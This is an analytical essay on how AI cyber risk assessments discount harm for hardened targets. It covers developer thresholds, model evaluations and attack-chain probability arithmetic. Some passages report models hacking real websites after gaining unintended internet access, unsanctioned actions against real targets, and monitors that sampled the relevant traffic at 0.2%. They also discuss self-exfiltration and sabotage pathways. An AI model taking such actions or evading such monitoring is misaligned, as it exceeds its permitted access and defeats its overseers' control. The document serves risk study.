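# How the assumption that targets are well defended ages in AI threat assessments

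## What a hardened target is and how it lowers a risk estimate

A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely a harm is, who could cause it and how bad it would be. Governments write them about hostile states and criminal groups. AI developers write them about their own models, because a model that is good at writing software can also help someone break into it. Many such assessments rate attacks on military networks, payment systems or power grids as unlikely, partly because those systems are hardened targets, meaning that their operators maintain the software, restrict access, monitor the networks and respond to intrusions. The discount is how much an assessor lowers the estimated likelihood of a harm because the target is hardened. If an attack would work half the time against an ordinary company and one time in a hundred against a central bank, the discount is fiftyfold.

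The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a new family of models, was published on 9 July 2026. It named three catastrophes that OpenAI wanted its safeguards to prevent: an intrusion into operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches; a flaw in widely used software that would let an attack spread by itself; and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. OpenAI judged that the attackers it considered, which were mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and cybercrime operations, all lacked the skill, staff, hardware or money to carry out such an operation while evading defences. GPT-5.6 was much better than earlier models at finding flaws and building attacks on them, possibly at scale, where the target was not hardened. But OpenAI wrote that these gains "do not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks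 above, especially for operations against hardened targets".

That sentence lowers the risk estimate, though OpenAI didn't say by how much. It could become wrong even if banks and power companies kept up their defenses. A model would only have to give the attacking groups what they lacked: a way to find unknown flaws in well-maintained software, turn them into working attacks without expert guidance, and carry out the attack before anyone stopped it, at a price a mid-sized group could pay.

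Part of this happened within weeks. On 7 August, 29 days after the card, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, kept much the same three catastrophes but now covered "both well-resourced actors and smaller operations, including attacks against hardened targets".

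None of this makes the July judgement false of GPT-5.6, but it can no longer be read as a fact about banks and power grids. OpenAI released Astra behind stronger safeguards, so criminals do not automatically gain the model's capabilities.

### The steps between an attacker and a goal

Software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things the owner never intended. A zero-day is a flaw like this that the people who could fix it do not know about, so no update against it exists. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw to gain access or control. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. Building the exploit may mean working out exactly which input will corrupt a program's memory so that it runs the attacker's code. In OpenAI's tests on hardened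 software, GPT-5.6 ran searches lasting several days and found credible leads, but it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

A single exploit rarely gets an attacker to their goal. The attack chain is the sequence of steps from first access to that goal. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which starts before first access. The attacker scouts the target, prepares the tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, sets up remote control, and finally steals, sabotages or extorts. A stage that takes a lot of the attacker's resources is a bottleneck and a good place for the defender to interfere, and hardening a target amounts to creating several of them.

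To see whether an attacker can complete a whole chain of steps, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It imitates a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The range has no active defender, meaning a person or program that watches the network and responds during an attack.

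### Three claims inside "well defended"

An assessor who calls a target well defended may mean that attackers cannot get in, that defenders will catch them in time, or that attackers who are already inside cannot do lasting damage. These claims depend on different equipment and staff. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. Three of the arguments for defenders correspond to these claims: attackers must penetrate every defence, defenders can observe their own networks, and defence can be resilient.

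The strictest way to keep attackers out is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside. Lohn lists the inconvenience of working in air-gapped facilities among the burdens that strong attackers impose on defenders. Most targets need some connection, so they rely on restricted access and prompt updates instead. Updates only protect against flaws that have already been found and fixed, so an attacker with a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet, may get into a fully updated system. Monitoring and backups are still in place when that happens.

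The claim that an attack would be "caught in time" depends on how well defenders monitor their systems and how quickly they respond. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) covered OpenAI's warning that models able to work alone for longer were opening the way to brute-force attacks, which succeed through the number of attempts. The article also included the reassurance that "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That may well have been right about a noisy attacker and an alert defender, but it doesn't apply where nobody is monitoring or where the attacker needs only a few attempts. OpenAI raised the possibility of attacks with fewer attempts in July, when it explained why it measures how consistently a model succeeds at breaking into web applications. A consistent model is cheaper to use, and it may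 also evade detectors that look for large numbers of attempts. A model that gets better at breaking in can therefore weaken the "caught in time" claim even if it has learned nothing about hiding.

A model can also get much better at breaking into systems without getting much better at evading detection. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran Astra and the strongest GPT-5.6 model on the same sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges against real software and hardware, Astra had 86 successes out of 226 and the older model had 34. On a smaller set of narrowly defined tasks, average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. The smaller set has only 22 tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the difference between the two gains is hard to attribute to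 chance. An assessor who had assumed that attackers could not get in would have had to revise the risk estimate heavily that month, and far less if the assumption had been that attackers would be caught in time.

The claim that an intruder cannot do lasting damage depends on containment, which limits what any one program or account can reach, and on recovery through spare equipment and tested backups. A browser's sandbox, for example, confines code that an attacker manages to run in the browser. Astra found a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. Irregular notes that under ordinary settings the attacker would need a further flaw to escape it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did build a full chain of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

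Whether a target can recover depends on what the attacker wants. A backup can restore deleted records but does nothing about stolen ones. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment if it notices soon enough, but a power company cannot undo the destruction of a turbine. The same network can therefore justify lowering the risk estimate a lot for one harm and hardly at all for another, and an assessment that rates "an attack on the grid" without naming the harm doesn't show which reduction applies.

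### Reputation, compliance and tests

Assessors call a target hardened because it has that reputation, because it complies with a security standard, or because skilled attackers have tried to break in and failed.

Reputation is the weakest, because it often belongs to a category rather than a particular system. Critical infrastructure, for example, is spoken of as heavily protected. Lohn points out that the United States counts sixteen sectors of it, including water, chemicals, transport and nuclear, and that the systems are so complex, varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult. An assessor can learn little about the smallest water utility from the reputation of the best-run power company, and an attacker is free to choose the utility instead.

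A compliance check at least concerns the system in question. It confirms that the owner installs updates, limits access and keeps logs. AISI recommends these measures and points organisations to Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme against common online threats. An owner who follows such a scheme will stop many attackers, but the check doesn't measure how far the measures reduce an attacker's chances. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives an example of a risk estimate lowered on the basis of compliance. It treats an AI system's takeover of a "fully patched" network whose owner follows "security best practices" as a low-probability, high-impact event for now, one that would first need progress in scripting, network exploration, reasoning and the planning of multi-stage attacks. Both quoted phrases describe compliance, and a fully patched network can still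 be vulnerable to a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch exists.

Two of AISI's ranges show how hard it is to predict an outcome from a list of defensive measures. One is the 32-step corporate network. The other has 23 steps and added protection, including antivirus software on every machine. OpenAI's July card describes the two as similar in difficulty overall. The strongest GPT-5.6 model took over the first in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished the second, although it reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts. Perhaps the added protection stopped it, or perhaps something particular to the last steps did. Either way, the descriptions of the two networks were not enough to predict the gap.

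Only a test measures how well a target is defended. It shows whether particular attackers, with a given amount of time, money and information, reached a particular goal, and the result holds only for those attackers. One of OpenAI's evaluations of Astra has 22 challenges in which the model must find and exploit flaws in runtimes, which run other programs, parsers, which read files, and proxies, which control outgoing traffic. The older GPT-5.6 succeeded against 1 of the 22 targets, and Astra succeeded against 10 of the same 22. A tester with only GPT-5.6, the July model, would have reported that 21 targets held, while a tester with Astra, the September model, would have reported 12. OpenAI adds that its own systems have further barriers behind this layer, so the result shows only that the assessment of this one layer is out of date.

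Tests can also measure how long a defence delays a particular attacker, which is far more useful than calling the target "hardened". OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used, hardened browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours, so the missing protections delayed it by about half a day. The conditions favoured Astra, which had the source code, up to 64 helper agents and no defender trying to stop it.

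A failed attack in a test proves less than a successful one, because the attacker may have run out of budget. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still making progress on its ranges when it reached the testers' computing limit. Success in an easy test can also overstate a model's ability. AISI's range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so when Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI declined to conclude that it could attack well-defended systems. Testers also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both reports can be true, but how much a reader lowers a risk estimate will depend heavily on which one they see.

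### Hardened against whom

Whether a target counts as hardened depends on who is attacking it. The same ministry network may be out of reach for a lone criminal, a long project for an organised gang and routine work for a large intelligence service. Lohn sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. States have large teams and networks that hide who is behind an operation, whereas most thrill seekers depend on tools that other people have made public. Insiders can do serious damage with little technical skill because they already have access, and an air gap does not stop someone who works on the protected side of it.

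Risk modellers build this dependence into their methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) forms its scenarios by combining types of attacker with types of target, and cites hobby hackers against critical infrastructure as a combination that generally does not work. Two pairs of its scenarios are designed to explore whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a template for asking a language model to estimate probabilities step by step along the attack chain. The template has blanks for descriptions of the attacker and the target, and the question has no definite answer if the attacker is left out.

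AI changes the discount by changing what goes into that blank. Rodriguez and colleagues say it does this by lowering costs. Discovering a zero-day can take months of expert research, and expensive stages like this have kept complex attacks largely to well-resourced groups. If a model can do the research for the price of its computing time, the barrier drops for everyone who can get hold of the model. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), AISI's scale of cyber capability grades tasks by the human expertise they demand, from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors. A gang whose model solves tasks at the top of that scale has something close to a state's skill for those tasks, but not a state's hardware or budget, which were also on OpenAI's list of bottlenecks in July. So the discount against the gang should shrink towards the discount against a state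 without necessarily reaching it. The discount against the state should shrink less, because the state already had the experts.

Evidence from real operations suggests that the gap between attackers has narrowed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several individuals seeking money and a state espionage operator. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This is strong evidence about labour, since one person was doing the work of a team, but weaker evidence about hardened targets, because an attacker with many possible victims can skip the difficult ones.

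## Where published assessments rely on strong defences

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle the most severe risks from their models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The definition of a threshold often includes the assumption that targets are well defended. If a developer defines a dangerous model as one that can break into hardened targets, a model that can only break into weak ones falls below the threshold, however many weak targets there are.

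*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. OpenAI's depend more on the target's defences than most of the others do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to running cyber operations at scale. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

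The Critical level also has two alternative criteria, which OpenAI restated in August. A model qualifies if, without human involvement, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits of every severity for them. It also qualifies if it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Both routes to Critical mention the target's defences, but the second route to High doesn't. A model that let criminals into thousands of clinics and small firms could therefore stay at High. That makes sense if all of the worst harms require getting past strong defences, but Lohn's point about the number and variety of critical infrastructure systems suggests that some don't.

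For attacks carried out from start to finish, the only difference between the targets at OpenAI's High and Critical levels is that High's are "reasonably hardened" and Critical's are "hardened". Suppose a model takes over a company network that has prompt updates, antivirus software and a small security team working office hours. OpenAI's definition doesn't settle which description fits this network. If an assessor calls it reasonably hardened, the takeover is evidence for High. If the assessor calls it hardened, the takeover may be evidence for Critical, provided the attack was also novel and the model was given only a broad goal.

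The word "many" makes breadth part of the test, so a single lucky break-in does not count as Critical. But the test does not specify a number, so whether Astra's results, such as its successes against 10 of 22 difficult targets, amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement.

These words affect how cautiously a developer acts. When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it restricted the model's network access, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It did this before it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Vague wording leads to caution when a developer has to show that a model is below the threshold, as OpenAI did here, but it would favour release if the developer had to act only once someone had shown that the model was above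 it.

### The other developers' thresholds

The thresholds differ in whether they describe the target, the attacker, both or neither. The table covers the levels most directly related to break-ins, so it leaves out Microsoft's lower levels and a Meta threshold on fraud.

| Developer and level | Target | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened", or not described | The model itself |
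| OpenAI, Critical | "Hardened", and on one route "many" systems | The model itself, without human intervention or with only a broad goal |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | A corporate-scale network protected according to best practice | An automated system |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Popular software that follows security best practices | An automated system |
| Microsoft, Critical | "Hardened", or not described | A well-resourced expert, or a low-skilled person |
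| Amazon | Not described | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not described | Not described |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Not described | Not described |

Only Microsoft specifies both a type of attacker and a hardened target. A model reaches its Critical level if it helps a well-resourced expert develop and carry out new and effective strategies against a hardened target. A model also reaches that level if it gives a low-skilled person a meaningful boost in finding and exploiting major flaws, regardless of how well the victim is defended.

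Google DeepMind's threshold depends indirectly on how well targets are defended. A model crosses it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and the probability depends on the target's defences. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, someone at Google DeepMind has to apply a discount for those defences, and an outside reader cannot see how large it was.

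To meet Meta's second threshold, a model must find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. If defenders speed up, a model of unchanged ability could drop back below the threshold. That is sensible, but it means nobody can apply the threshold without estimating how fast defenders work.

The Frontier Model Forum also points out that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill. Developers generally have no threshold for what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model, although these groups may be able to cause the most harm. This gap matters for hardened targets because a state team that is one exploit short of getting into a power company needs only a little help, which a test designed around novices could easily miss.

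### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's old threshold covered the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. The current version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them, and one concerns AI that automates research and development.

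Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the same four subjects. For each, it describes the threat, the relevant models, their capabilities and the safeguards in place, then gives an overall rating. The ratings ranged from "very low" to "low", with substantial uncertainty about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not rate offensive cyber, so there was no published estimate that a change in attackers' abilities could overturn.

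In an appendix, Anthropic says it chooses threats by looking for harms that are both large and likely, and in which AI would play a clear role. It also compares each scenario with history, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. The appendix doesn't apply these criteria to cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that the historical test excluded them. But the test can introduce the discount for strong defences without anyone mentioning defences. Catastrophic attacks on hardened targets have been rare partly because few attackers could carry them out, and an assessor needs to estimate how a new model would change that number.

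Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report still had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the document. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", mainly because models in a British government test took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos 5 model from general release because of its offensive cyber ability, so it had not ignored the subject. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds the omission odd. Thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks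 are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

The August report also contains an argument that works much like the discount, except that the target is Anthropic and the attacker is its own model. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control and another in which it undermines safety research. To reach the end of a pathway, the model would have to get a long series of things right, and Anthropic judges that current models are not capable enough to do so. A companion argument starts from the defender's side:

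1. A model trying to cause harm would probably have to make several attempts.
2. Many of the attempts would take place where Anthropic's monitors could see them.
3. The monitors would catch at least one.
4. Once Anthropic had caught one, it could probably prevent the catastrophe.

An assessor could make the same argument about a criminal gang targeting a bank. The argument is reasonable as long as each step is difficult for the attacker. But a more capable model is likely to improve at many steps at once, so a pathway that needs ten things to go right can become much easier within one generation of models.

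The companion argument also needs monitors that cover the right activity, and the evidence that they do is poor. Thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all involved a type of traffic that the monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

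### Results that leave hardened targets out

Developers and testers often warn that their results do not extend to hardened targets. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range without defenders and declined to conclude that it could attack well-defended systems. Such caveats are honest, but readers can easily infer too much from them.

A successful test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test. The caveat means that nobody has established how much more it could do. It does not show that the model would fail against a hardened target, and an assessor who cites it as a reason for a low estimate is treating missing evidence as evidence of inability. If anything, success against easier systems should slightly raise the estimate for harder ones, because many of the skills are the same.

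OpenAI's July sentence about GPT-5.6 has this form. Taken literally, "do not necessarily collapse the bottlenecks" means only that the model's gains don't prove the bottlenecks are gone. The low estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as the multi-day searches in which GPT-5.6 failed to produce a complete exploit on its own. Such failures are much stronger evidence than a caveat. A statement that testers saw no successes against hardened targets could mean that they never tried, so readers need to check whether they did.

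Test scores can also overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum notes that hacking exercises give the model an explicit objective, which a real attacker might not have, and that some models may have seen published solutions in training. Both inflate scores. Scores can be too low when testers give the model poor tools, and developers have no standard for which tools to provide.

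### The missing measure of hardness

None of the six companies' thresholds defines a hardened target by something a tester could measure. Meta comes closest, but its two examples of best practice are compliance checks: a fully patched network, and one where users need a second proof of identity besides a password. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges "limited consensus" on what counts as best practice, and suggests that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means.

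Anthropic is much more specific about its own defences. In February it described how it protects its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a model. It aims to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. It also excludes the non-state groups, about ten by its estimate, that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains from zero-days.

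This shows whom the target is hardened against, and therefore what would make the claim go out of date. If models enable more groups to build such chains, Anthropic's security could stay the same and still stop a smaller share of its potential attackers. The company seems to expect something like this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that model capability was improving faster than defences were maturing, and that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers Anthropic had excluded. The report listed ten security controls but redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A public list of weaknesses would help a thief, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check how well defended the target is.

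The research institute RAND has proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the class of attacker it should stop. Anthropic uses the fourth level as a rough guide to the security that developers would need at two of its thresholds, and adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers. RAND describes each class of attacker by its people and money. The third class is an operation with up to ten people and $1 million, such as one by a large criminal gang. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading state, with up to 100 people and $10 million. An assessor could also describe the defences of a bank or a power company by naming the strongest class of attacker that they should be able to keep out.

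The same classes appear in the definition of a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, a future AI system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. To qualify, it would have to match at least RAND's third class. The definition gives numbers for the attacker but doesn't specify how strong the network's defences must be. This is a problem because criminal gangs of the size described in the third class already exist. If they can break into well-defended networks, those networks were never hardened against them. If they can't, an agent that only matched them would not meet the definition. "Well-defended" needs its own position on the scale before anyone can tell whether such an agent exists.

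Developers have reasons for leaving this to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum argues that security changes constantly as people discover new flaws and patch old ones, so an ability that is advanced today may be ordinary later. It adds that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Anthropic used to require specific lists of controls at each of its safety levels and found them "overly rigid". It now says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore be very different from another's.

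Judgement also becomes harder as models approach a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Thezvi no longer takes developers' thresholds literally. Thezvi expects a company to rewrite a threshold if the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has crossed none. Thezvi credits the companies with good release decisions so far, but argues that advance commitments are meant to bind people who will be looking for excuses when a release is due.

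The developers' reasons count against a permanent definition of "hardened", but not against a dated description of the target in each assessment. The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the tools, skills and resources an attack would need and which vulnerabilities are in scope. For a hardened browser, that would mean stating the version, the protections switched on, the attacker's time and budget, and whether anyone was defending the browser.

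## The arithmetic of the discount

Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on expected harm, and an assessor who estimates expected harm usually multiplies three numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do it like this for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The discount for a hardened target should apply to the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year and each success costs $10 million. A fiftyfold discount, from one success in two attempts to one in a hundred, cuts the expected harm from $500 million a year to $10 million. But hardened targets are often the ones where a success would cost the most. If each success cost $1 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year even after the discount.

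Part of the discount can also be in the first factor, the number of attempts, because attackers who expect to fail don't try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of past attempts is presumably zero, and zero multiplied by any improvement is still zero. The assessor therefore has to estimate a new number from scratch, which is much harder than scaling up an old one.

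The probabilities and times in the worked examples below are illustrative. They show how fast a discount can change but don't estimate its size for any real target.

### Small gains over many steps

If an attack chain has k independent steps and each works with probability p, the whole chain works with probability p^k. With ten steps:

| Reliability of each step | Success of the whole chain | Discount, compared with certain success |
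|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 35-fold |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9-fold |
| 97% | 74% | 1.4-fold |

Raising each step's success rate from 70% to 90% makes the whole chain twelve times as likely to work. This removes most of the discount, even though each step still fails one time in ten. An assessor who sees only test scores for separate skills could easily call the improvement incremental.

The effect doesn't require every step to improve. Anterola and colleagues took a chain of steps from a ransomware model and raised the chance of spreading through the network from 50% to 80% and the chance of getting data out from 70% to 95%. With the other steps unchanged, the chain's chance of success rose from about 5% to about 12%. They treat the chain as a placeholder because the borrowed probabilities were meant for a different kind of attack.

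An attacker can also pass some steps in more than one way. If two independent ways each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An assessor who considers only one will overstate the discount.

### Cheap attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With P at 0.1%, 100 attempts give 9.5% and 1,000 give 63%. The cost of an attempt therefore matters a great deal, even when each one will almost certainly fail. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Such a cut would let an attacker whose budget covers 100 attempts make 1,000. The starting cost is poorly known, however. In a 2025 review of offence and defence, Lohn mentions estimates for the cost of offensive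 operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

If the attacker makes all 1,000 attempts against one bank, 63% is the chance of breaking into that bank. If the attacker instead tries 1,000 banks once each, 63% is the chance of breaking into at least one, while the risk to any particular bank is still 0.1%. Every bank could then correctly report a tiny risk to the regulator, even though a break-in somewhere is more likely than not.

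A success rate as low as 0.1% is also very hard to confirm. A tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. By the same standard, ten failures in a row rule out only rates above about 26%. One model succeeded in two of ten attempts on a cyber range, and Anterola and colleagues point out that this result is consistent with any true rate from about 3% to 56%.

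Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, combined the formulas for steps and attempts and found, somewhat reassuringly for defenders, that the number of defences they need grows more slowly than the number of attackers. Each extra independent defence multiplies an attacker's chance of success by p, the chance of beating that defence, so a few more can offset a large rise in attempts when p is low. To offset ten times as many attempts, a defender needs roughly one more defence if attackers beat each one 10% of the time, seven more if they beat it 70% of the time, and 76 more if they beat it 97% of the time. The reassurance therefore holds when the extra attackers are weak, but mostly disappears if AI makes attackers both more numerous and more reliable.

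### The race against detection

Defences that an attacker can break may still protect a target if the defenders detect and expel the attacker before the attack is complete. Suppose an attacker has to get past ten defences and needs four hours for each, while the defenders need ten hours to notice and expel an intruder. They will stop the attack at the third defence. Now suppose a model attacks with the same skill but works ten times faster. It gets past all ten defences in four hours, six hours before the defenders would have expelled it.

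In practice, detection times vary. Lohn treats detection as random and assumes that attackers cover their tracks, so defenders can only catch them at the defence they are currently attacking. The chance of finishing undetected is then e^(−T/D), where T is the attacker's total time and D is the average time defenders take to discover an attack. If D includes response time and is ten hours, a 40-hour attack succeeds 1.8% of the time, a 20-hour attack 14% and a four-hour attack 67%.

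If defenders also become ten times faster, the attacker's chance falls back to 1.8% under the same formula. If they can't, they would need ten times as many defences, each taking the attacker as long as the old ones did.

### Where the simple formulas go wrong

The steps in a real attack are not independent. Anterola and colleagues note that multiplying their probabilities is still exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have worked. Multiplying averages across attackers instead exaggerates the discount. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of all attackers succeed at each step 97% of the time while the other half succeed 43% of the time. The average is 70% per step, which suggests that 2.8% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 37%, because the capable half completes all ten steps most of the time and the other half hardly ever does. The same error occurs if the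 attackers are alike and the targets differ.

Attempts aren't independent either, but assuming they are usually overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. If every attacker uses the same model and it cannot get past a particular defence, the attackers may learn no more from 1,000 attempts than from one. Lohn found that similarity between attackers helps defenders more than similarity between defences hurts them.

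Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has only about a 9% chance of succeeding, because a lockout is ten times as likely to come first. Good monitoring can thus limit what repeated attempts achieve, but only against a single target. An attacker who moves on to another bank has a fresh chance, unless the banks share what they have seen.

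If an attack chain includes a step the attacker can neither do nor avoid, its success rate is zero, however likely the other steps are to succeed and however many times the attacker tries. This is the largest possible discount, but a single new model could remove it. Assessors therefore need to know whether a model could supply the missing ability. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a blackout costing $100 billion. Such a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers seemed to lack operational capacity, which a model that only writes exploits would not give them.

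Finally, the formulas hold everyone's behaviour fixed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that attacks should surge once they become very profitable, and that defenders should improve once they are losing too much money. The surge makes the discount fragile, because a higher success rate also brings more attempts, but better defences restore it, at least for defenders who notice their losses and can afford to act. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who attract more attackers and defenders who find and patch flaws. Above a critical rate of attraction, the number of successful attacks no longer settles at a stable level. Defenders can raise that critical rate by dividing their resources well between finding flaws and patching them.

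### Published estimates

Few researchers have put numbers into these formulas for AI. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models worms that destroy data, reports that little published work explains how AI's cyber capabilities might lead to harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is the most detailed effort so far, covering nine scenarios from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. The researchers split the number of attack attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and estimated how each factor would change as AI scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model playing five different experts supplied them for the other eight.

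With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, while in others it mostly made attacks more likely to work or more damaging. The two exceptions were espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where, according to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead or hinder attackers.

The ransomware results are the closest thing in the study to a test of the discount. In the study's estimates, AI led more groups to attack small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large, better-defended ones. This is weak evidence that the discount holds, because the estimates for large companies came from simulated experts. In the one scenario where humans also gave estimates, they expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The infrastructure results were more mixed.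 As AI approached perfect benchmark scores, attackers increasingly turned to large facilities, but their successes grew less there than at small ones.

The study is also becoming outdated. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected one of its two benchmarks as an indicator of risk because models were already scoring about 93%. The study also leaves out any response by defenders, partly because its researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

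Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, with open public access, would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm a year. Phishing, email fraud and common malware, none of which requires breaking into a hardened target, account for 73% of that. The remaining $18 billion or so comes from more capable attackers. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves, call the split between types of attacker a modelling choice, and assume that AI gives defenders no help. For one class of skilled attacker, they take the chance of success from AISI's undefended 32-step range, so the figure doesn't account for attackers being caught.

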